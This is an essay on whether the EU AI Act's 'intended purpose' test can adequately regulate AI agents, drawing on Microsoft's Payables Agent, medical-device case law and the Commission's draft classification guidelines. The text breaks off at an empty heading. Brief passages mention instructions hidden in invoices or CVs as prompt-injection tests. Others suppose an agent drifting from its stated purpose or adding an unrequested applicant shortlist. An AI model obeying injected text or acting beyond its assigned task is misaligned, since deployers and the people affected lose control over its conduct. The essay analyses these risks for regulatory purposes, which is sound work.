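# Whether declared configuration and intended purpose are enough to regulate AI agents

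## The claim, and what an agent's declared configuration contains

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools over several steps, with little human involvement. Companies already use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants and process invoices. In the European Union, the main law covering them is the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act). It works largely like older product law, in that the legal duties attached to a system depend on the use its maker states for it, called the intended purpose. This method suits agents less well than ordinary products, because an agent works out many of its steps only after its maker has described it. Some regulators and companies hold that existing law is adequate, while critics want it amended. Much of the dispute is about how far a description written in advance can determine what an agent will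 do.

Payables Agent, a feature of Microsoft's Business Central accounting software, monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices. When one arrives, the agent extracts the amounts and line items, searches the customer's vendor list for the sender, proposes a ledger account for each line and drafts a purchase invoice. If it cannot identify the vendor, it stops and asks for help. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent creates only drafts and never posts an invoice without a person's explicit approval.

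### The parts of a declaration

An agent's declared configuration is everything that the companies behind it state about its set-up. For Payables Agent it looks roughly like this:

| Part | What a company can state | Payables Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | The use the agent serves, and for whom | Drafting purchase invoices from standard invoices that known vendors send by email |
| Instructions (the "system prompt") | Text that gives the model its role and its constraints | Not in Microsoft's FAQ, which describes the tasks in ordinary prose |
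| Tools | Functions through which the agent reads or changes other systems | Reading the mailbox, extracting text, searching vendors and past transactions, writing drafts |
| Permissions | The data and actions open to the agent | Permission sets that the customer's administrator assigns |
| Memory | Stored information that the model can draw on | The customer's past invoices and accounting decisions |
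| Approval points | Steps at which a person must agree | Creating a vendor; turning a draft into a purchase invoice |
| Limits | Caps on volume, money or time | 100 emails a day; PDFs of at most 5 MB and 10 pages |

The last row has no spending cap because Payables Agent cannot make payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes other finance agents that check an invoice against a purchase order, route it for approval and then trigger the payment. The operator of such an agent could declare limits on the size of each payment, the total paid per day and the agent's running time.

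The rows differ in how far they constrain the agent. A purpose statement describes what the agent is for, but by itself restricts nothing. The system prompt works only as far as the model follows it. The accounting software checks the permission set, so if the administrator has not given the agent access to payroll records, a request for them fails whatever the model produces. An enforced permission is a limit like this one, which software outside the model imposes. Microsoft states that Payables Agent cannot exceed the permissions it has. In the memory row, a company can truthfully declare that the agent draws on past invoices, but the declaration will stay the same while the invoices change every week and the agent's suggestions change with them.

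The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, draws a related distinction between an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, and its autonomy, how far it decides when and how to act. Tools and permissions mostly determine the action-space. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved, from approving every step to reading the logs afterwards. Two agents with identical tools can therefore behave quite differently if one must follow a written procedure and the other is told to use its best judgment. A regulator may also learn almost nothing from an accurate tool list. IMDA gives the example of a "computer use" agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. A declaration can list that tool in one line, but the agent can use it to do nearly everything a person could do on the same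 computer.

### Model, scaffold, provider, deployer

The items in the table depend on two layers of technology, the model and the scaffold. The model is a trained language model that takes in text and produces text, including plans and requests to use tools. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It gives the model instructions and memory, carries out its tool requests, returns the results and repeats the loop until the task ends. Payables Agent uses a model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and its scaffold includes the mailbox connection, the vendor search and the approval screens.

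The law makes a similar distinction. Nannini and colleagues stress that an agent is a system and not a model, so when an agent runs on another company's general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks), regulators have to deal with both the model and the system. The model's developer has duties that do not depend on any single intended purpose. The AI Act splits the duties for the system between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority in a professional capacity. Microsoft is the provider of Payables Agent, and a furniture wholesaler that switches it on is a deployer. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

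A declared configuration therefore often comes from more than one party. Microsoft writes the purpose statement and the approval points, but the wholesaler's administrator chooses the permission sets and decides which staff may delegate work to the agent. IMDA also counts the suppliers of external tools among the parties involved, and advises that nobody should be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own. It concedes that current practice lags behind. Most authorisation systems use fixed, predefined scopes, whereas agents in complex settings may need permissions that change with the task, and some agents start other agents. For such agents, a declaration made at installation describes only the configuration at that time.

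### The argument in five steps

The case for relying on declarations can now take the form of an argument:

1. Before an agent goes into use, regulators need to know what it is for.
2. The declaration gives them that information.
3. The agent's conduct follows the declaration closely enough.
4. Other legal tools catch the remainder.
5. So the declaration suffices as a basis for regulating the agent.

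Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 2 can fail when a provider is vague or acts in bad faith, for instance by excluding a use in its terms of service while promoting it in its advertising. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) already address this practice. A careful and honest provider can satisfy step 2.

Step 3 is an empirical claim about machines. Microsoft may describe Payables Agent sincerely and still be wrong about what it does with an unusual invoice. The agent could simply make an error, such as misreading a total. An attacker could hide instructions in a PDF. Or the agent's operative goal, the objective that best predicts what it does, might differ from the stated purpose or come to differ while the agent runs. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, and product law is least prepared for the last.

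The weaker step 3 is, the more the argument depends on step 4. If agents nearly always keep to their declarations, the other legal tools need to cover only rare exceptions. If agents often depart from them, the law as a whole may still be adequate, but mainly because of those other tools rather than the declaration. Much of the public argument shifts between claiming that declarations are enough and claiming that the law as a whole is enough.

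### Four jobs for a declaration

"Closely enough" in step 3 has no fixed meaning either. It depends on what the regulator wants to use the declaration for. There are at least four possible uses: placing the agent in a legal class, deciding what to test, assigning responsibility, and keeping the agent's conduct within bounds during use.

A roughly accurate declaration is usually enough to determine an agent's legal class. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's regulatory profile depends on the domain it operates in, the kind of external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal architecture. An agent that processes invoices mainly raises questions of data protection. Much the same software becomes a high-risk system, the category with the AI Act's strictest duties, when it is used to assess people's creditworthiness. A declaration can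 state the agent's domain, its actions and whose rights they affect, but it has to be kept up to date. The industry body AAIF gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. Its *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises teams to review the class whenever the purpose, data access, tools or affected users change. In the summariser example, a person changes the agent's job, so a person can also update the declaration.

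A declaration that lists an agent's tools and permissions is a much better guide to testing than the purpose statement alone. Microsoft reports that it ran Payables Agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios with different vendors, formats and line items, and compared the results with those of human reviewers. Anyone could derive these tests from the purpose statement. The company also tried malicious invoices and user instructions meant to get around the safety measures. A tester couldn't derive those from the purpose statement, but could think of them by looking at the tools and asking who else can send mail to the mailbox. However, IMDA considers it hard to test every possible outcome before release, and recommends a gradual roll-out with monitoring.

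Assigning responsibility is the job a declaration can still do when step 3 fails. Suppose a fraudulent vendor turns up in the wholesaler's books. If Microsoft declared that creating a vendor requires human approval, and the wholesaler recorded who had the power to approve, an investigator can ask whether the approval step malfunctioned or a clerk clicked through it. The record remains useful even though the agent departed from its purpose, because that departure is what the investigator is trying to explain. The investigator will also need a log of what happened, which no advance statement can contain. Payables Agent acts under its own user identity so that the log attributes each action to it.

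Keeping conduct within bounds is the most demanding of the four. A regulator classifying an invoice agent can tolerate one strange result in ten thousand, but the wholesaler can't if that result sends money to a thief. The purpose statement does not directly limit what the agent does, and the instructions limit it only as far as the model follows them. The enforced permissions are the real limit, but an agent allowed to write drafts can still write a hundred bad ones. Payables Agent relies on a human reviewer to catch them. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable so far.

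### Who holds which version

The European Commission, which helps to enforce the AI Act, says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of its public service desk, that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although "AI agent" is not a legal term. This means only that the rules apply to agents, not that the rules work, let alone that a declaration of purpose is what makes them work. On the same page, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has described agents as covered "mainly" through their general-purpose elements, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. But Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that the lawmaker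 Sergey Lagodinsky asked for clarification, warning that the definition might miss agents' autonomous actions.

In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson went further and told reporters that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the question was about a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of the most advanced models. The Commission's fuller answer appealed to step 4 by pointing to the duty of those models' providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life.

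Outside Brussels, the usual position is that existing law applies to agents, and it doesn't rest on any particular theory of declarations. The law firm Ashurst's *DRCF* reports that the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum share this view. The technology trade association CCIA, in its *Response to Call for Views* (2025), told the same forum that general legislation specific to agents "would not be appropriate". Erica Finkle, AI policy director at Meta, told TechTarget that consumer law, contracts, sector rules and companies' own safety tools serve as guardrails. On the other side, a European policy committee of the computing society ACM wants the AI Act amended and wants controls that operate while an agent runs, as ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* reports. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is not ready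 for agents* makes a narrower objection about privacy, which is that when an agent keeps taking in new information, there is no longer a single "original purpose" to which its later use of the data can be tied.

Singapore comes closer than any other government to making declarations central. The first of the four parts of IMDA's framework asks organisations to choose suitable uses and set an agent's limits and permissions before deployment. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that a May 2026 update kept that structure. But IMDA says that some risk always remains after these measures, which rules out the strong claim.

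Nannini and colleagues' position is less clear. In a footnote, they place a system that modifies its own goals or domain of use without outside intervention in "the domain of science fiction", which would make step 3 fairly safe. But their main conclusion is that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements, which weighs against step 3.

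Two trade associations that commented on the Commission's draft guidelines come closest to making the strong claim. ACT, which speaks for small developers, asks the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to confirm that classification follows a system's "stated intended purpose and instructions for use" and not the theoretical capabilities of the underlying model. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) goes further in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It wants the Commission to accept in the guidelines that it is "sufficient to provide a statement in contract or in product documentation" that a system should not serve a safety function. BSA adds that a system's class should be assessed when the system goes on the market or into service.

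A general-purpose system can serve countless uses, and no provider can block every foreseeable risky one. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that if the law counts all these uses as intended, intended purpose becomes a "capability test" and the line between general-purpose and high-risk systems disappears. BSA would place the duties on whichever company puts the system to the risky use.

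Both associations write about the legal class and responsibility. Neither asserts that an agent's conduct will stay within its declaration, so the full five-step argument is a reconstruction, not anyone's stated policy. But BSA's remedy depends on a downstream company having changed the use. If the agent acts outside its stated purpose when no one has changed its configuration, there is no such company.

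## Intended purpose in product law before AI

BSA wants legal duties to fall on whichever company changes a system's use, an idea that comes from product law much older than AI. The AI Act took "intended purpose" from EU product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains. Medical devices are the best example of how the concept works, because judges have had to apply it to products that are hard to classify, including software.

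### Why the law asks about use

Many products are risky in one use and nearly harmless in another. A psychologist studying attention and a neurologist looking for epilepsy can use the same amplifier to record electrical signals from the brain. If it distorts the signal, the psychologist may publish a wrong result, but the neurologist may give a patient the wrong drug. A legislator who wrote one set of rules for the amplifier, regardless of its use, would have to either require clinical evidence even for the psychologist's research or leave the neurologist's patient unprotected.

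A 1935 US Senate report, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites in the Federal Register (2021), explained that a product's use would determine its legal category. Under a 1993 European directive on medical devices, the manufacturer's intended purpose determined whether a product was a device and, if so, which of four risk classes it belonged to.

Someone has to state a product's intended purpose before it goes on sale, because the checks take place before there are users to observe. The manufacturer is the obvious choice, since it designs and tests the product and writes the instructions. A device that passes the checks carries the CE mark, by which the manufacturer indicates that it meets EU requirements. The mark lets the device circulate throughout the EU, but only for the intended purpose the manufacturer stated.

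### The definition and two court cases

Article 2(12) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, now defines a device's intended purpose as the use indicated by the manufacturer's own data. Those data can appear on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials or statements, and in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's continuing assessment of clinical data about the device. The definition in Article 3(12) of the AI Act follows the same pattern.

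The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the concept in 2012, in *Brain Products* (C-219/11). The Dutch company BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, to researchers in cognitive science. BioSemi stated on its website that the system was "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease". A competitor, Brain Products, sold a similar system to clinics and had put it through the medical-device checks. The company argued that ActiveTwo needed the same checks because a doctor could use it for diagnosis.

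The Court sided with BioSemi. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), the judges noted that the directive constantly refers to patients, whereas BioSemi's customers studied healthy volunteers. They also relied on the directive's aim of helping goods move freely between member states. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* reports that the Advocate General, the Court's independent legal adviser, had worried that a wider reading would make it impossible to market products designed for researchers. So a product isn't a medical device just because it is technically capable of a medical use.

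*When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* (Minssen, Mimler and Mak, 2020) analyses *Snitem* (C-329/16) as the first decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union on that question. A French decree required national certification for programs that help doctors to prescribe drugs. The trade association Snitem and Philips France objected that some of these programs were already medical devices with a CE mark, so France couldn't demand a further certificate. The Court largely agreed (*Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*). It held that a program is a medical device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of interactions or excessive doses, even if it doesn't act on the body itself. A program that only archives patient data, or gives the name of a generic drug, is not a device, even when used in a hospital.

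One product can contain both medical and non-medical functions. The Court held that only the medical modules need the CE mark, and Commission guidelines make the manufacturer responsible for identifying each module's boundaries. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device* applies this reasoning to AI tools. A program that transcribes a consultation may count as administrative, while one that ranks possible diagnoses probably doesn't. The distinction is easier to apply when the two functions are separate pieces of software than when one language model does both, depending on the user's question.

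General-purpose software mostly stays outside medical device law. A spreadsheet doesn't become a medical device when a ward uses it to calculate doses. This keeps office programs free of device rules, but classifying products by intended purpose is of little use when a product has no specific purpose.

### From the purpose to the tests

Suppose a company sells a prescription checker like the one in *Snitem*. It declares that the program warns hospital doctors about drug interactions and excessive doses in adult inpatients. That sentence determines most of the safety work that follows, as a comparison with a wider purpose shows:

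| Safety work | Adult inpatients only | Children added |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Missed interactions; so many false alarms that doctors ignore them; an outdated drug list | The same, plus tenfold overdoses when someone misplaces a decimal point in a child's weight |
| Tests | Known dangerous combinations and adult dose limits, counting misses and false alarms | Separate limits by age and weight, down to newborns |
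| Instructions | Use for adults only; keep the drug list current | Enter a recent weight before each check |

This dependence appears in the Medical Device Regulation's definitions. "Performance" means a device's ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer stated. A benefit-risk determination covers use for that purpose, and the clinical evaluation covers use as the manufacturer intended. Article 5 also requires a device to meet the general safety requirements "taking into account its intended purpose". The company could therefore prove that its checker is safe for adults without having any evidence about children.

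This gives manufacturers a reason to declare a narrow purpose, which needs less evidence. The definition limits this incentive by counting advertising and sales statements as evidence of purpose. For example, an "adults only" label does not settle a device's purpose if the company's brochure shows a paediatric ward. Article 7 of the Regulation also prohibits misleading claims about what a device is for.

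### Limits on the manufacturer's word

Regulators and courts never treated the manufacturer's statement as conclusive. In *Brain Products* the Advocate General proposed that a product that by its very nature can only serve a medical purpose should, as an exception, be a medical device whatever its maker called it. The Court did not take up the point. Covington also noted that it was unclear what happens if a manufacturer labels a product as non-medical and then sells it to a hospital for medical use.

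EU lawmakers later closed part of this gap. Annex XVI of the Medical Device Regulation lists products that have no intended medical purpose but, according to the European Commission, resemble medical devices in functioning and risk. For example, a declared cosmetic purpose no longer keeps coloured contact lenses out of the Regulation, because they can damage an eye as badly as corrective lenses can. However, the annex covers only the product groups that its drafters named in advance.

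In July 2026 the Court returned to the subject in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a dispute about blank plastic wristbands for identifying patients. The manufacturer's brochure cited statistics on medical errors and explained how wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. A German fair-trading association argued that this made the wristbands medical devices, and that the distributor should have checked for a CE mark. The Court disagreed. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the Court required both that the manufacturer's data indicate a medical use and that the product be objectively able to perform a medical function. The wristbands met neither condition, because the brochure described only identification and a blank wristband cannot diagnose or treat anyone.

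Under the ruling, therefore, medical claims alone don't make an ordinary product a medical device. The reverse case, in which a manufacturer denies a medical purpose that its product plainly serves, matters more for safety. Osborne Clarke believes that deleting medical language won't take a real device outside the Regulation, but that may be too confident. If the test requires both a medical function and a medical purpose in the manufacturer's data, a capable product with a sincere and consistent disclaimer can still fall outside the definition of a medical device, as ActiveTwo did.

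The Court also assessed the wristbands as the manufacturer supplied them, although everyone expected hospitals to print patient details on them later. Sidley warns against inferring much from this about products that customers configure themselves, because the judges hardly discussed what printing might change.

### The American test

US law lets regulators consider more evidence of intended use. The eCFR's *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses*, the federal rule for devices, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. If a company labelled an amplifier "for research only" but sold it mainly to neurology wards, those sales would be evidence against the label.

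The reference to design and composition dates from 2021, when the FDA completed a revision that had taken nearly six years. Some companies and trade groups had argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The agency replied in the Federal Register that the statute uses "intended", not "claimed", a point it borrowed from the four Supreme Court justices who dissented in a 2000 tobacco case. The majority had left the question open. The FDA also cited a 1976 House report that allowed the government to consider a product's actual use when deciding whether it is a device.

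American and European regulators both start from the manufacturer's intended purpose but can look at different evidence for it. The EU definition directs regulators mainly to the manufacturer's documents, and judges have added a check on the product's function. The American rule lets the FDA infer the manufacturer's intent from the product and its customers. That approach would suit an AI agent better than reading its purpose statement, because an agent's tools and permissions are part of its design, but it would still be an inquiry into what people intended.

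### Off-label use and who answers for it

Doctors often use products in ways the label doesn't cover, which lawyers call off-label use. If a doctor uses the adult prescription checker for a 12-year-old, that use is off-label. The doctor may do this because the FDA does not generally regulate how doctors practise medicine. The doctor is responsible for the decision under malpractice law.

The manufacturer's position depends on what it did. If evidence shows that its real intended use differs from the one the FDA cleared, the device can count as misbranded, and The National Law Review notes that civil or criminal penalties may follow. A sales representative who recommends the checker to children's hospitals creates that kind of evidence. But the 2021 rule does not treat a company as intending a new use solely because it knows that health care providers use its approved product that way, as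 Ropes & Gray's *A Question of Intent* (2021) explains. That knowledge can still count alongside other evidence, according to the wording that Outsourced Pharma (2021) reproduces.

That protection lets a manufacturer collect reports of off-label use, including reports of harm, without automatically taking on a new intended use. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have a reason to avoid learning how doctors use its products.

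The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable general rule for doctors. A device has to comply when people install, maintain and use it in line with its intended purpose, so the CE mark doesn't cover off-label use. Whether the doctor or the hospital is liable for such use then depends largely on national law. Under Article 16, a business that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's duties.

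### Approving changes in advance

A significant change to a cleared medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. This suits software poorly, because software changes far more often than a scalpel does, and its maker may want to retrain it every few months. In December 2022 the US Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a device together with planned changes that the manufacturer describes in a predetermined change control plan.

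The FDA's final December 2024 guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of the prescription checker might plan to retrain its warning model every quarter on new records from adult wards. The protocol would specify which records the company may use, which test cases it must keep out of the training data, and how many dangerous combinations the new version may miss. If the new version misses more than that, the company can't release it under the plan. The plan should also state whether updates happen automatically and whether every hospital receives the same one.

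The changes should keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on adult records could qualify, but extending the device to children would ordinarily require a new submission. In effect, the FDA approves a range of behaviour instead of a single version, and the manufacturer shows at each update that the device is still within it. This works only for changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance and test before release.

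### The assumptions behind the method

All of these rules assume that the product has no aims of its own. When the prescription checker misses an interaction, an investigator looks for a coding error, a gap in the drug list or a careless user, and doesn't need to ask what the checker was trying to achieve. "Purpose" can therefore mean the manufacturer's purpose without causing confusion. Software before AI agents gave almost no reason to doubt this assumption. Even a program that learned from data usually learned one task, such as sorting scans into normal and abnormal, and people decided what happened next.

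The rules also assume that a product's behaviour is fixed by its design, or varies only within limits that the manufacturer has tested. A pacemaker adjusts to the heartbeat, but its maker knows the range. Software already fit this assumption poorly, and change control plans are one response. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a hospital program sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month, and also alters its fairness constraints and the way it explains its results. Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers make changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but doctors find the explanations useless, and many of them think they are working with a different system, although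 the provider insists that it is the same one.

The declared purpose was triage throughout, so it can't settle that argument. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements that define its proper functioning, and how well it meets them. The triage program has become a new system by that test, unless the provider had specified the changes in advance. Ferrario is right to look beyond purpose, but the test is too strict if taken literally, since even a trivial fall in performance would produce a new system. A regulator would need to set a tolerance, like the acceptance limits in a change control plan.

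Finally, the rules are based on the assumption that people cause departures from the intended purpose. A doctor decides to use the checker on a child, a sales representative recommends that use, or a hospital adapts the checker. Each can be warned, fined or sued. In the triage case, software had already made the responsible person harder to find, because the provider and the hospital were changing the same program during the same weeks. Investigators would need good records to separate the two sets of changes, but every change still began with somebody's decision.

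## How the EU AI Act applies intended purpose to agents

The AI Act keeps product law's assumption that a person or company decides what a product is for, so an agent on the European market goes through the same steps as any other AI system. Its provider states an intended purpose, which largely determines the agent's legal class. If that class is high-risk, the provider must manage the agent's risks as the Act prescribes. Anyone who later gives a high-risk purpose to an agent that was not high-risk takes over the provider's duties.

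The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the definition of intended purpose unchanged, but postponed the duties for high-risk systems and changed the first provider's duties to a company that repurposes its product. It also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes that shows which kinds of system an outside assessment body is competent to check. The codes do not affect an agent's class.

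### Whose statements count

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the circumstances of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that use. Medical device law relies on similar documents, but the AI Act adds the technical documentation, which is the most likely of these to describe an agent's tools and permissions.

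Even so, the intended purpose covers much less than the declared configuration, since only the provider's statements count. The permission sets that the furniture wholesaler's administrator chooses for Payables Agent are part of the agent's configuration but not of the purpose that Microsoft declared. A deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions, connect a new database and let the agent send email, and its intended purpose under Article 3(12) is still whatever the provider wrote. The deployer's choices affect the agent's class only if they amount to a new purpose, which Article 25 covers.

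The definition also does not cover the objectives the agent itself pursues. Elsewhere the Act describes an AI system as software that produces outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives", which can include objectives that nobody wrote down, but the classification rules do not mention them.

### How the purpose determines the class

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses named in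 the annex count, so most software for schools or employers is not high-risk.

On the Annex I route, the test covers more than the provider's purpose. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Suppose a manufacturer builds an agent into a lift to save electricity by adjusting its speed. The declared purpose is unrelated to safety, but the agent would be a safety component if a fault could injure passengers.

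The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 call the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under one of the uses listed in Annex III (paragraph 70). Annex III does not also test what happens when a system fails. The guidelines equate the Act's phrase "intended to be used" with the purpose that the provider defines (paragraph 77). If that purpose includes no listed use, the system cannot be high-risk under Annex III. The assessment takes place before the system goes on the market or into service (paragraph 78).

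An agent's autonomy therefore does not directly affect whether it falls under Annex III. A provider can't take a hiring agent out of the annex by adding a button for a recruiter to approve each result, and a hiring agent that works without any approval doesn't enter a stricter class. The Commission regards human oversight as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid being classified as one.

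Human involvement can matter indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3) that the Commission calls a filter. A system with an Annex III purpose is not classed as high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for someone else's assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must document its reasoning before release. National authorities can ask to see the document. A system never qualifies if it profiles people by using personal data to evaluate their performance, reliability, behaviour or similar traits.

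Providers could try to exploit the filter by dividing a high-risk job among several small agents. One agent might extract facts from CVs, another compare those facts with the job description, and a third send interview invitations to the closest matches. The first and third could each qualify as a procedural task. Paragraph 75 of the draft prevents this by treating linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission explicitly applies this rule to agentic systems if the linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

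Paragraph 90 is less carefully drafted. It denies the exemption to any component of a "complex interconnected" system, and gives agentic systems as an example without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, it would deny the exemption to a harmless date-sorting component merely because an agent uses it. The missing condition may be a drafting slip, since the paragraph also refers back to a passage about natural persons when it evidently means the one about linked systems.

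### The status of the guidelines

These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national authorities to follow them, and a company that classifies its agent differently will need good reasons. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still cited the draft on 12 November, and no adopted text had been found by early December.

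Legal 500 summarises the draft differently from paragraph 70, saying that the key consideration for employers is a system's actual influence on employment decisions. The text supports both descriptions. The purpose stated in the provider's documents determines whether a system falls under Annex III, and the system's influence on decisions then determines whether the filter can exempt it from high-risk classification. An employer who looks only at influence would therefore miss the first step.

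### Managing risks for a stated purpose

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, add any risks found after release, and take measures against all these risks. Before release, it must test the system against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose.

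The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants could work out many of these tests from the agent's purpose. It could submit pairs of identical CVs under a man's and a woman's name and count how often the ranking changes. It could also shuffle the order of the files, or hide an instruction to the agent in one applicant's CV. The threshold might be that at most one pair in a thousand changes places. A provider whose stated purpose is "help with any office task" cannot derive tests this way, because it cannot list the tasks, let alone set an acceptable error rate for each.

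Article 9 could also require a provider to consider whether its agent might depart from the stated purpose. The European Parliament and Council list "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. But those requirements apply only to systems already classed as high-risk, so Article 9 does not oblige anyone to investigate whether an agent whose declared purpose looks harmless might behave harmfully.

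Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The provider of a hiring agent defines the purpose, chooses the class, sets the test thresholds and judges the results itself before any authority becomes involved. Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can correct these judgments later.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An updated edition of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*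 (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

Systems already in lawful use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer's ranking agent that went into service in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Making the exemption depend on design changes suits a product whose behaviour follows from its design, but an agent that draws on a growing memory may behave quite differently in 2029 even though nobody has redesigned it.

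### When a deployer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider, and takes over the provider's duties, in three cases. The first two are if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. The third is if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. This case matters most for agents because a deployer can change what an agent does without changing its code.

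Suppose a software company sells the document assistant that someone later connects to hiring records. The assistant searches, summarises and drafts documents, and all the company's materials for it exclude hiring, lending and the other Annex III uses. The furniture wholesaler buys it to summarise supplier contracts. The software company is the provider, the wholesaler is the deployer, and the assistant is not high-risk.

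Then the wholesaler advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 200 applications. Its personnel department connects the folder to the assistant and changes the assistant's instructions so that it scores every applicant against the job description and lists the best five. Annex III covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates, and the European Commission gives an automated ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system. The assistant is covered even though a recruiter reads the list and may overrule it, because the ranking appreciably influences the decision. The filter doesn't exempt it either, since scoring people's suitability is profiling.

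The wholesaler has therefore become the provider of a high-risk system and is still its deployer. Once the duties apply, it will need a risk management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before it uses the assistant to rank anyone. The software company is no longer the provider of that system, although it is still the provider of the same assistant for its other customers.

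Small differences in the facts lead to different results:

| Situation | Provider | Class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler has the assistant summarise supplier contracts | Software company | Not high-risk |
| The wholesaler has it organise CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Software company | A listed use, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| The wholesaler has it rank the applicants | Wholesaler | High-risk |
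| The wholesaler has it rank the applicants, after the software company advertised it for every kind of office work and excluded nothing | Software company | High-risk from the start |

The database and the ranking may need the same model, tools, permissions and files, and differ only by a sentence of instructions that any recruiter can type. It's unclear whether a single request would count as changing the system's intended purpose, or whether the wholesaler would have to adopt ranking as a regular practice. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer this.

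Article 25 is harder to apply if the wholesaler asks only for neutral summaries of the applications, and the assistant adds a shortlist that the recruiters begin to follow. An authority could argue that the wholesaler adopted the new purpose when its staff started relying on the list. Before then, no person or company had modified the purpose, and Article 25 imposes duties only on people and companies that take some action.

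### What the first provider owes

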